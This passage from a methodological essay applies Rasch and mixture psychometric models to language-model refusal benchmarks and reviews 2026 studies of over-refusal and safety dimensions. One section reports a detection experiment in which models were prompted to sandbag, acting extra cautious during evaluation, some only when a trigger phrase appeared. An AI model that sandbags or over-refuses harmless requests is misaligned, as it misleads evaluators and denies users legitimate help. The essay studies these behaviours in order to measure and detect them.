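| Harmless, plain words | +2 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
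| Expected refusals | | | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The thresholds come from the earlier formula, with weights for both wording and harm in each class. In the wording-based class, alarming words have a weight of 3 and harm has a weight of 1. The weights are reversed in the harm-based class.

In the pooled data, respondents refuse the two middle prompts equally often, so a single Rasch model gives both prompts the same threshold. Within each class, however, the two thresholds differ by 2 logits, in opposite directions for the two classes. A single population in which everyone gave both cues a weight of 2 would produce exactly the same refusal rates, with thresholds of −2, 0, 0 and +2. Refusal rates per prompt therefore cannot distinguish two strategies from one compromise between them.

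### What a single scale gets wrong

The Rasch model is attractive because it has a property that Rasch called specific objectivity. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) explains that a comparison of two people does not depend on which items they answered, and a comparison of two items does not depend on who answered them. With two classes, neither is true, and equal total scores no longer mean equal behavior.

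Among respondents that refuse exactly two of the four prompts, about 80% of the wording-based class refuse the two alarming ones, so they refuse one harmless request and help with one harmful request. Only 11% refuse the two harmful prompts and so make no mistake, compared with 80% in the harm-based class. This difference doesn't show up in the totals, because both profiles contain the same four numbers in a different order, which makes the expected totals equal at every level of strictness. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) review methods for finding items that work differently for respondents from different groups who have the same trait level, and they note that such differences can cancel in a total when they run in opposite directions.

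The row contains some evidence about the class. Among respondents that refuse two prompts in total, refusing just the two alarming ones is e², or about 7.4, times as likely in the wording-based class as in the harm-based class. If the classes are equally large and have the same distribution of totals, such a respondent has an 88% probability of being in the wording-based class. With three prompts of each kind, the ratio for refusing just the six alarming ones is e⁶, or about 400.

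Threshold differences also depend on which language models the analyst tests. In the table below, every respondent has strictness 0, and only the mix of classes changes. The apparent gap is the threshold of the harmful, plainly worded prompt minus the threshold of the harmless, alarmingly worded one, both calculated from the pooled refusal rates.

| Share in the wording-based class | Refusal, harmless and alarming | Refusal, harmful and plain | Apparent gap in logits |
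|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 27% | +2.0 |
| 90% | 68% | 32% | +1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.0 |
| 10% | 32% | 68% | −1.6 |
| 0% | 27% | 73% | −2.0 |

No prompt and no respondent has changed between the rows. If a benchmark's maintainers add a dozen models from a developer whose training produces wording-based refusal, the thresholds will move. When the existing models take different subsets of the prompts, their estimated strictness will move too, even though their answers are the same as before.

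A change of prompts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose respondent C is wording-based with strictness 0, and respondent D is harm-based with strictness 0.5. On the four prompts, C has 2.00 expected refusals and D has 2.30, so D ranks as stricter. After the analyst adds two more harmless prompts with alarming words, C has 3.46 and D has 3.06. Expected totals could not reverse in a single Rasch model, because the stricter respondent is more likely to refuse each prompt. Chance can reverse observed totals in any model, but averaging over many repeated tests would not remove this reversal.

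### When one scale survives

Hidden groups don't always damage the scale. Suppose one group of language models is lenient and another strict, but both have the same threshold profile. Wallin and Huang show that such a mixture is indistinguishable from a single class in which strictness has an unusual distribution, perhaps with two humps. If f_g(θ) is the distribution of strictness in class g, the probability of a row is

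Σ_g π_g ∫ P(x | θ) f_g(θ) dθ = ∫ P(x | θ) [Σ_g π_g f_g(θ)] dθ.

The term P(x | θ) is the same for every class, so it factors out of the sum, and the right-hand side is an ordinary Rasch model. Its thresholds apply to every AI model, and equal total scores still mean equal strictness.

Raising all of a class's thresholds by one logit does not break the scale either, because it affects the answers in the same way as making every member one logit less strict. If each class follows a Rasch model, one scale fits all of them only when the gap between any two prompts i and j, δ_ig − δ_jg, is the same in every class g. Under Rost's rule that thresholds sum to zero, the classes must then have identical profiles. Wallin and Huang add that a changed gap shows that two items work differently relative to each other, but not which of the two changed. For the same reason, we can compare the strictness of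 C and D only if their classes share a common scale, which the zero-sum rule alone does not provide.

A single scale fits worse the more the two classes differ in how they weight wording and harm. If one class weighted wording at 2.2 and harm at 1.8, and the other did the reverse, respondents with strictness 0 would refuse the two middle prompts 55% and 45% of the time in one class, and 45% and 55% in the other. One scale would then be a reasonable approximation for many purposes.

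Whether one scale fits also depends on the choice of prompts. The harmful prompt in alarming words and the harmless prompt in plain words are 4 logits apart in both classes, so one scale would fit a benchmark made up only of such clear-cut prompts. But that benchmark would contain no evidence of the two strategies, and its good fit would not show how the same language models treat the other two kinds of prompt.

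### Does a fitting Rasch model yield an interval scale?

The disagreement over whether logits form an interval scale remains even if there are no hidden classes. Perline and colleagues argue that a Rasch model that fits the data can yield such a scale. Physical measurement often relies on combining objects. Two lumps of clay joined together weigh as much as the sum of their separate weights, but nobody can join two abilities or two levels of strictness. Additive conjoint measurement, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, doesn't require combining objects. It starts from the order of the cells in a table. If that order meets the theory's conditions, each row and column can be given a number so that adding the row and column numbers reproduces the order of all the cells, and these numbers lie on interval scales with a common unit. The Rasch model has this additive form, since the log-odds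 of refusal equal θ − δ.

Two of the conditions, independence and double cancellation, concern the order of refusal rates. Under independence, the prompts must have the same order for all respondents, and the respondents must have the same order for all prompts. Double cancellation involves three respondents K, L and M and three prompts X, Y and Z. If L refuses X at least as often as K refuses Y, and M refuses Y at least as often as L refuses Z, then M must refuse X at least as often as K refuses Z. When each side of a comparison is written as a difference θ − δ, adding the first two comparisons gives the third, because the terms for L and Y cancel.

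Perline and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released convicts, which the US parole board used to predict how parole would go. They also ran a program that searches for any additive scale. The person values from the two methods correlated at 0.997 and the item values at 0.985. The Rasch model seemed to fit overall, and only one item fitted clearly worse than expected. However, the difficulty of six of the nine items changed significantly between people with low and high total scores, so the acceptable overall fit had hidden a failure of the invariance that makes the model attractive.

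Grouping respondents by total, as they did, can also hide latent classes. Suppose both classes in the four-prompt example are equally common at every total. The pooled refusal rates are then:

| Total refusals | Harmful, alarming | Harmless, alarming | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 99% | 85% | 85% | 30% |

This table satisfies both order conditions. Adding row values of −1, 0 and 1 to column values of 1.5, 0, 0 and −1.5 reproduces the order of all its cells. But the groups share an order of prompts that neither class has.

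The psychologist Joel Michell raises the more basic objection that an attribute may be ordered without being quantitative. One respondent could then be stricter than another, but not by any definite amount. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, Michell argued in 2002 that researchers must first obtain evidence that an attribute is quantitative, and that no area of traditional psychometrics had yet produced any. He called psychometrics a pathological science because it assumes that attributes are quantitative without testing this, and disguises the omission.

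In reply, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why psychometrics is not pathological*, accept that the criticism is relevant to classical test theory but consider it largely irrelevant to item response models such as the Rasch model. In their view, these models use probabilities because measurement involves error, not because their users stopped thinking critically. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that the reply does not refute him. In a passage that Ward quotes, he notes that textbooks list reasons why a model may not fit, such as unequal item discrimination, but never consider that the attribute might not be quantitative.

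*The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, a later paper that Borsboom co-wrote, traces the dispute to what counts as an empirical relational system, meaning the observable objects and relations that the numbers represent. Conjoint measurement needs an order among cells, but in a Rasch model the cells contain probabilities, which nobody observes directly. According to the paper, whether an order among probabilities qualifies is an unsettled philosophical question.

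Michell also argues, in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (2014), that error plays a paradoxical role. If respondents were perfectly consistent, each would refuse every prompt below its strictness and none above it, and the answers would show only an order. The distances on the Rasch scale come from how often respondents deviate from that order, so removing the error would also remove the information about distance.

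Language models change both sides of this dispute. Perline and colleagues had to group people because they could not ask one person the same question repeatedly and get independent answers. An analyst can do this with a language model by starting a new conversation each time, and can then test the order conditions for each respondent separately. In the four-prompt example, the independence condition would fail because C refuses the harmless but alarming prompt more often than the harmful but plain one, and D does the opposite.

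The amount of error in a language model's answers depends partly on its settings. Most models choose words with some randomness, which is controlled by a parameter called temperature. If a refusal depended on a single choice between two opening words, halving the temperature would double every log-odds, so two respondents 1 logit apart would then be 2 logits apart. Michell's concern about error therefore matters in practice, because gaps in logits are comparable only between respondents tested at the same settings.

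### Models that specify the strategies in advance

With Rost's model, the analyst works out what each class means after the fit. *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1987) describes a model for which the analyst writes down, before fitting, the possible strategies and the features that should make an item hard under each. Fitting the model then estimates how much each feature matters and how many people use each strategy.

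Their main example is a test in which people decide whether two drawings show the same object after a rotation. Some people turn the object in their mind, so items get harder as the angle grows. Others compare features one by one, so items get harder as the number of features grows. Mislevy and Verhelst imagine three items in which these demands run in opposite directions:

| Item | Rotation | Features to compare | Difficulty for rotators | Difficulty for comparers |
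|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Even if three quarters of people rotate, someone who fails only the first item has a 72% probability of being a comparer. The crossed prompt set follows the same design. An analyst would code each prompt for alarming words and for harm, then let the weights of the two codes differ between classes.

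The approach can also find separate groups in data that an ordinary Rasch model seems to fit. In a second example, Mislevy and Verhelst created data for four items and 1,200 test-takers, of whom 1,000 followed a Rasch model and 200 guessed at random. An ordinary Rasch model fitted acceptably (a chi-square of 7.16 on 8 degrees of freedom), but it estimated the easiest item's difficulty as −0.32 instead of the true −0.51. A model with a class for guessers estimated −0.50 and put the share of guessers at 16.4%, close to the true 16.7%.

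This method depends on listing the right strategies. If some language models refuse prompts that resemble their training examples, as Xue and colleagues' work suggests, coding prompts for alarming words and harm won't capture the reason. Mislevy and Verhelst also assume that each person uses one strategy throughout. They suggest adding a class for people who switch, for example those who use whichever strategy is easier for each item. For refusals, the equivalent would be a class of models that refuse when either cue is strong enough.

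The Saltus model (Latin for "leap"), which Mark Wilson developed in the 1980s to study how children's thinking develops in stages, assumes less. The analyst sorts the items into groups, and the difficulties of all items in a group shift by the same amount from one class to another. Wilson (2004), in *The Saltus Model*, explains that this requires far fewer estimates than giving each item a separate difficulty in every class. A shift can also favor the less advanced class. In one of his examples, certain items are harder for the more advanced class because its greater knowledge leads it to a wrong answering strategy. *Marginal maximum likelihood estimation for a psychometric model of discontinuous development* (Mislevy and Wilson, 1996) also lists such reversals among the patterns that Saltus can describe.

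In the four-prompt example, going from the wording-based to the harm-based class raises the threshold of the harmless, alarming prompt by 2 and lowers that of the harmful, plain prompt by 2. A Saltus model would apply these shifts to all prompts of the same kind. For two classes and 398 prompts of the four kinds, the models compare as follows:

| Model | What the analyst decides beforehand | Numbers that determine the thresholds |
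|---|---|---|
| Rost's mixture Rasch model | Nothing about the prompts | 794 |
| Saltus | Which prompts shift together | 400 |
| Mislevy and Verhelst's model | Which features raise or lower each threshold | 4 |

With fewer than a hundred respondents, the smaller models are more realistic, but they can find only the kinds of difference the analyst built into them.

Clean shifts of this kind can also appear in a population without any groups. Rijmen and De Boeck, in *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch*, describe such a population, in which each person has one level for one set of items and another level for a second set. Among people with the same difference between the two levels, a single Rasch scale describes all the items, with one set shifted relative to the other. Each possible difference therefore acts like a latent class, and the population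 is equivalent to a Saltus model with infinitely many classes. In simulations of this population with 1,000 people per dataset, a mixture Rasch model with only two classes still reproduced the predicted shifts.

Rijmen and De Boeck found the same ambiguity in real answers. In a study of verbal aggression, 316 psychology students reported whether they would want to curse, scold or shout in four situations and whether they would actually do it. A two-class model separated the students by shifting all the "do" items about one logit in one direction and all the "want" items about one logit in the other. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the two-class model scored 8143 and a model with two continuous levels per student scored 8135, so the data gave no reason to prefer two kinds of student. Refusal data could show the same pattern if language models vary continuously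 in how readily they refuse harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts with plain ones.

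## What psychometric studies of refusal data have found so far

The answers about verbal aggression could not show whether students fell into two groups or varied continuously, and refusal data from language models pose the same problem. In 2026, several research teams analyzed safety benchmarks with item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model. No published study seems to have fitted a latent class model or a mixture Rasch model to refusals across AI models. The existing work can therefore show whether and where a single scale fails, but not how many refusal strategies there are.

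### Three alternatives to a single scale

If a single scale does not fit, respondents must differ in something besides strictness. In the simplest case, the log-odds of refusing prompt i are

θ − mᵢ − c·dᵢ,

where mᵢ is the prompt's average threshold, dᵢ is the prompt's shift, and c is a second number that belongs to the respondent. In the earlier four-prompt example, the average thresholds are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the shifts are 0, −1, +1 and 0. Setting c to 1 gives the thresholds of the wording-based class, and setting it to −1 gives those of the harm-based class. The possible analyses differ in what they assume about c:

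| Analysis | Assumption about c |
|---|---|
| Single scale | The same for every respondent |
| Known groups | One value per group, with groups taken from a label such as the developer |
| Several dimensions | Any number, estimated for each respondent |
| Latent classes | One of a few values, with each respondent's value unknown |

When the groups are known, the shifts are called differential item functioning (DIF). In a multidimensional model, c is a second trait alongside strictness, so a mixture Rasch model with two classes is a two-dimensional model in which the second trait has only two values. Adding a second dimension will improve the fit if such classes exist, but also if c varies smoothly between respondents. Only the distribution of c distinguishes these cases, and the studies from 2026 mostly test whether one number per respondent is enough to fit the data.

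Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues fitted models with several dimensions, as did Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026). Stewart and colleagues also compared known groups of AI models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, compared versions of the same prompts in different languages. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, used a single scale for each benchmark.

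| Study | Respondents | Prompts or questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 models, of which 134 in the analysis of dimensions | 5,255 from eight benchmarks |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models | 398 from one benchmark |
| Ai2 | 100 open-weight models | More than 34,000 from 16 benchmarks |
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 models | 315, each in ten languages |
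| Spagliardi and colleagues | 29 to 82 models per benchmark | 100 to 11,435 in each of six benchmarks |

Human tests are usually the reverse, with thousands of people and far fewer questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution that AI benchmark data often depart from the human testing conditions for which statisticians developed the standard estimation methods.

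### The trade-off between harmful and harmless prompts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each AI model, at temperature zero, and scored it with the benchmark's own method. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks, so every AI model received eight estimates. They then correlated these estimates across the 134 AI models with complete data.

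The estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both have correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with the estimates from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. An answer scores 1 on OR-Bench-Hard, so the negative correlations mean that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

A single strictness scale predicts this trade-off. Extra strictness raises the odds of refusal on every prompt, so a stricter model scores higher on HarmBench and lower on OR-Bench-Hard. If models differed only in strictness and the estimates contained no error, the correlation would be −1. The observed correlations leave 41% to 55% of the variance unshared. Differences in strategy could explain some of this, as could measurement error and differences between the scoring methods.

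Two hidden classes could produce a correlation of this size. Suppose that the wording-based and harm-based classes from the four-prompt example are equally common, that strictness has a standard deviation of 1 logit in each, and that all the harmful prompts contain alarming words. The two classes then treat the harmful prompts alike. On the harmless but alarming prompts, wording-based respondents behave as if they were one logit stricter than they are, and harm-based respondents as if they were one logit more lenient. The correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would be

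−1 / √(1 + 1) ≈ −0.71.

However, a population without classes gives exactly the same correlation if c is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On a plot of one estimate against the other, the two classes would form parallel lines 2 logits apart, whereas the population without classes would form a single cloud.

The trade-off also means that averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one safety score partly cancels out differences in strictness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 prompts, chosen one at a time to suit each model, could reproduce the models' ranking on this average. The rank correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that all three measured strictness in the same direction.

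### One factor or three

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to find out how many traits underlie the eight estimates. This method explains the correlations among many scores by a smaller number of underlying quantities, called factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. The researchers kept three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

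The strictness factor covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) and a set of adversarial prompts called AHB. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse. The two factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01), even though Do-Not-Answer is nominally a refusal benchmark. Scores on a refusal benchmark therefore may not reflect a model's general readiness to refuse.

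The contextual harm factor rests on only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose estimates correlate at 0.58. They are also the only two that use string matching, which searches the reply for set phrases, so part of this factor could reflect how models phrase their replies. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as summaries of which benchmarks go together, and they regard only the existence of at least two dimensions as firmly established. When they fitted the dimensions directly to the individual prompts, one criterion favored two dimensions, while predictions for models left out of the fit kept improving up to four dimensions, by less each time.

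None of the three factors separates wording-based from harm-based refusal, but the analysis of eight scores had little chance of finding such a factor. The study classifies only one of the eight benchmarks, OR-Bench-Hard, as a test of over-refusal. A factor has to explain a correlation between at least two scores, so anything peculiar to OR-Bench-Hard counts as unexplained variance. If half the models over-refuse because of alarming words and the other half don't, that difference could be entirely within the unexplained variance.

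### Refusals caused by a planted phrase

In another experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deliberately created something close to wording-based refusal. They wanted to detect sandbagging, where a model behaves differently during an evaluation than it otherwise would. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to all 196 HarmBench prompts, in others only to the kind of harm the model handled worst, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared.

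For each run, they calculated a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a row of answers is given the respondent's estimated level. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of ordinary models.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On prompts with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 |
| On its weakest kind of harm | 28 of 31 |
| On all prompts | 11 of 31 |

Caution on all prompts raised the estimated level by a median of 1.69 logits, which looks like ordinary strictness. The two selective forms raised it by only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits but produced unusual patterns of refusals. A table of refusals can therefore reveal a reaction to particular words even when the total barely changes.

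But this method works best when the strategy is rare. The triggered rows looked improbable against thresholds estimated from models that had not received the instruction. If half of those models had shared the same trigger, the thresholds would have fallen between the values for the two groups, and neither group would have stood out. A mixture model is better suited to that situation.

Ordinary models with similar levels also give different answers to many of the same prompts. Of the 8,911 possible pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any benchmark. The models in these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items, or about 21%. Chance alone could produce this much disagreement, so it does not by itself show that the models use different strategies. Two independent respondents that each score 1 with probability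 0.88 on every item would also disagree on about 21% of items.

### Different kinds of harmful request

Stewart and colleagues examined whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains the HarmBench results, using models' answers from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. The leaderboard's three other sets of harmful prompts were not useful for this because the models passed 92% to 94% of them on average. The models passed 67% of the HarmBench prompts when an answer counted as a pass only if two AI judges both gave it the top safety score.

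HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. To compare models of the data, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. The last column converts each log-loss L into e^(−L), a typical value of p.

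| Model of the data | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass probability for each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, not specified in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

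The poor result in the top row is not a fair baseline. A two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the answers used for estimation at least as well. The published information criteria imply that it fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not reach the best solution. Separating the three types of request still improved the predictions in all five random splits of the data, compared with the best one-dimensional result (0.322).

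Much of this improvement comes from copyright. Scores on the copyright prompts correlate at only 0.45 with scores on direct requests and 0.60 with scores on contextual ones, while scores on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on what it memorized in training. A model that tries to comply but doesn't know the text may pass without refusing.

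They therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright prompts. A single dimension gave a log-loss of 0.293, and separate dimensions for direct and contextual requests gave 0.278. Separate dimensions did better in all five splits, but the improvement was small, with the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rising from 74.6% to 75.7%. The one-dimensional fit used the same kind of two-parameter model that had failed on the full set, so a Rasch fit to the same prompts would have been a useful check.

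These results reject a single scale for HarmBench as a whole and give weaker evidence against one for the non-copyright prompts. They reveal little about wording-based refusal because every prompt asks for something the benchmark counts as undesirable, so the data don't show which models would also refuse a harmless request with the same words. Direct requests may contain more alarming words than contextual ones, and if so, a difference in strategy could contribute to the gap between them. Stewart and colleagues didn't code the prompts for wording, so this can't be checked from their data.

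### OpenAI and Anthropic models

If one trait explained all the answers, two models with the same level of it should have the same chance of passing each prompt, regardless of developer. Stewart and colleagues tested this with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, which had similar average pass rates (87% and 89%, respectively).

Their main method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, sorts the models into three bands by estimated level and compares the two developers' odds of passing a prompt within each band. With 398 prompts, some differences will look large by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 datasets without developer differences and recorded the largest value in each. They set a strict cutoff at the value that only 5% of these maximums exceeded, and 13 prompts were above it. A second method, which used the estimated level directly instead of bands, flagged 17.

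The result depended on how they matched the models. When they estimated separate levels for direct, contextual and copyright requests, and matched models on the level for the relevant type, the number of flagged prompts fell from 13 to 1 by the main method and from 17 to 2 by the other. To see how this can happen, suppose two models each pass 300 of the 398 prompts, but one passes 90 of the 100 copyright prompts and 210 of the rest, while the other passes 50 and 250. Their totals are equal, but they pass 70% and 84% of the 298 prompts that don't involve copyright. An analyst who matches them on the total will find many prompts that seem to favor one developer, although a difference in how the models handle copyright is enough to explain the pattern.

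Separate matching can also hide real differences in how a developer's models handle one type of request because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, the separate levels come from the same answers being tested. A few differences remained when they used seven topics instead of the three types, mainly in cybercrime, where one method flagged two prompts and the other flagged four. The test also treats models from one developer as independent, although they often share training methods and data.

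Comparing developers can reveal hidden classes only if strategy is associated with developer. Suppose 60% of one developer's models and 40% of the other's are wording-based, and all the models have strictness 0. On the harmless but alarming prompt in the four-prompt example, the two developers' refusal rates would be 55% and 45%. This gap is only 0.37 logits, although the two strategies differ by 2 logits, and it would be very hard to detect with only 32 models. If both developers had the same mix, there would be no gap. For the same reason, although Stewart and colleagues flagged no prompts when they compared closed models with open ones, their result doesn't rule out classes that occur in both groups.

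### The same prompts in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues concluded instead that a single scale was justified, and that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They ran the 315 MultiJail prompts, each in English and nine other languages, ten times on every configuration, which produced 1.9 million answers. In a factor analysis, the strongest dimension accounted for 7.4 times as much of the variation as the next. They had decided beforehand that a ratio above 3 would justify a single scale. A second dataset, XSafety, narrowly met that threshold with a ratio of 3.3.

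This result may differ from the HarmBench result for several reasons. MultiJail has no separate copyright category, and models have much less room to differ on it because the configurations answered unsafely only 2% to 28% of the time. The 61 configurations are also far from independent, since they are 16 models run with different sampling settings, including temperature. On the estimated scale, two versions of the same model differed on average by only 0.04, while two different models with similar failure rates differed by 0.47. A latent class analysis of these data might therefore find a class that is little more than several versions of one model.

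Strong agreement across kinds of harm is also compatible with different refusal strategies. Wording-based and harm-based respondents both refuse openly harmful requests, which make up most of MultiJail. The exceptions could be more useful for telling the two strategies apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as open to a harmless reading, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. A benchmark that counts refusal as the safe response to such a prompt rewards over-refusal.

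Zhang, Patel and colleagues also estimated DIF, but their known groups were languages rather than kinds of model. They asked whether a prompt was harder to handle safely in Swahili, for example, than expected from the difficulty of its English version and the general difficulty of Swahili. Some of the largest shifts had mundane causes. In the Bengali version, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm it. DIF can therefore result from a faulty prompt rather than from a difference in how respondents decide.

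The study's closest result to opposing classes is that models differed in which language was least safe. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's, while the rest did worst in another language. This resembles the differences in how prompts rank that mixture Rasch models are used to find. However, the division did not carry over well to XSafety. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations were no longer in the group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. If the groups reflected a stable trait of the models, their membership should have changed less.

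### Reasoning as a second dimension

Ai2 analyzed safety benchmarks together with tests of general reasoning, such as mathematics and science questions. Without information about the purpose of each benchmark, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. These are the sizes of the correlations between three of the benchmarks and each dimension:

| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
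|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Ai2 reports the safety correlations as negative, presumably because the estimated scale runs from safe to unsafe. XSTest, which mixes harmless and harmful prompts, is split between the reasoning and safety dimensions. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts correlate more with reasoning, while the 2,000 harmful ones correlate with safety.

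Extra strictness brings no clear benefit on a benchmark like XSTest, because a stricter model gains points on the harmful prompts and loses them on the harmless ones. To do well on both, a model has to tell them apart, and the correlation with reasoning suggests that better comprehension helps. Harm-based refusal may therefore be easier for more capable models, so a latent class analysis meant to find refusal strategies could end up sorting models by capability.

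The evidence on this point is mixed. In the experiments with inserted harm words, the two largest Qwen models reacted most strongly. Ai2's sample includes only models released by March 2025, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

### Why a good fit can hide two classes

Spagliardi and colleagues report the most favorable results for measuring safety on a single scale. On each of their six benchmarks, a two-parameter model ranked the AI models almost exactly as the raw safety scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. It also reproduced the share of AI models that handled each item safely, with a typical error of at most 4 percentage points. They conclude that the assumptions of item response theory appear reasonable for these benchmarks, but concede that safety may not be a single trait.

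Neither result would change much if there were two classes, as the earlier example with ten respondents like A and ten like B shows. An analyst has to check which prompts the same respondents refuse to detect the classes.

Some of the benchmarks also produce few failures to analyze. On one set of adversarial conversations from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 95%. Item response theory still spreads these models over almost five units of its scale, which Spagliardi and colleagues see as an advantage of the method. But a model that handles 99.9% of 1,000 prompts safely has failed on only one, which is far too little evidence to suggest a strategy.

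Their study mainly aims to make safety testing cheaper, which could make hidden classes harder to find. When prompts were chosen to suit each model, 17 of HarmBench's 400 reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.90. The method selects prompts with high Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about a respondent's level. In a two-parameter model, it equals a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's sharpness and P is the probability of a 1.

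Prompts that divide the classes score poorly by this measure. Consider respondents with strictness 0, half of them wording-based and half harm-based. A prompt with a threshold of 0 in both classes has an information value of 0.25. The harmless but alarming prompt, with a threshold of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, has the same overall refusal rate, but its information value is about 0.15, or 38% less, because averaging the two classes' curves produces a flatter one. A procedure that keeps only the most informative prompts for a single scale will therefore tend to drop the prompts that could show that a single scale is wrong.

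## How refusal strategies show up in the data

A prompt can separate wording-based from harm-based refusal only if the two strategies lead to different answers. They rarely do on plainly harmful prompts, because these usually contain alarming words as well. In the earlier formula, θ + aW + bH, such a prompt has W and H both equal to 1, so only the sum of the weights for wording (a) and harm (b) matters. A respondent with a = 5 and b = 1 then gives the same answers, apart from chance, as one with a = 1 and b = 5, and adding more such prompts doesn't help distinguish them.

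Plainly harmful prompts also produce little variation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* web page has a response matrix for six older language models and 938 prompts that models should refuse. The share of harmful replies ranges from 0.3% to 9.1% across the models, and about 97% of all cells contain the same score. Stewart and colleagues set aside three prompt sets because models passed nearly every item, and one of these was the harmful half of XSTest.

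### Four kinds of prompt

A crossed prompt set adds harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests in plain words. The table shows how often respondents with different strategies are expected to refuse each kind. Besides the familiar strategies, it includes a blanket refuser, which declines requests regardless of their content, and a topic refuser, which declines anything about certain subjects.

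| Strategy | Harmful, alarming | Harmless, alarming | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-based | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Harm-based | Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
| Blanket | Equally often | Equally often | Equally often | Equally often |
| By topic | Depends on topic | Depends on topic | Depends on topic | Depends on topic |

A blanket refuser and a very strict respondent have different threshold profiles, but they are easy to confuse because both may refuse nearly everything. A blanket refuser's thresholds are all about equal, so if it refuses 30% of all prompts, it refuses about 30% of each kind. If a wording-based respondent refuses 30% of all prompts, most of the prompts it refuses contain alarming words.

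Refusal by topic can look like another strategy if topics are unevenly spread across the kinds of prompt. For example, if all the harmless prompts with alarming words concern violence and all the harmful prompts in plain words concern fraud, a respondent that refuses to discuss violence but helps with fraud will seem to be refusing based on wording. To prevent this, each topic needs prompts of all four kinds. Ten topics with five prompts of each kind would make 200 prompts.

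Some models treat one topic very differently from the rest. In *OR-Bench*, Claude 3 Opus refused 39% of difficult harmless prompts about sexual content, but 90% to 99% of those on each of the nine other topics. The smaller Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku refused 95% and 87% of the prompts about sexual content, so the exception did not extend to the whole Claude 3 family.

The four kinds of prompt also show how a respondent combines the two cues. Under the formula, alarming words add the same amount to the log-odds of refusal whether or not the request is harmful. A respondent that refuses when either cue is present would instead refuse often in three of the four columns, and one that refuses only when both are present would refuse often in just one. Testing this requires prompts that respondents sometimes refuse and sometimes answer.

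### What XSTest and OR-Bench supply

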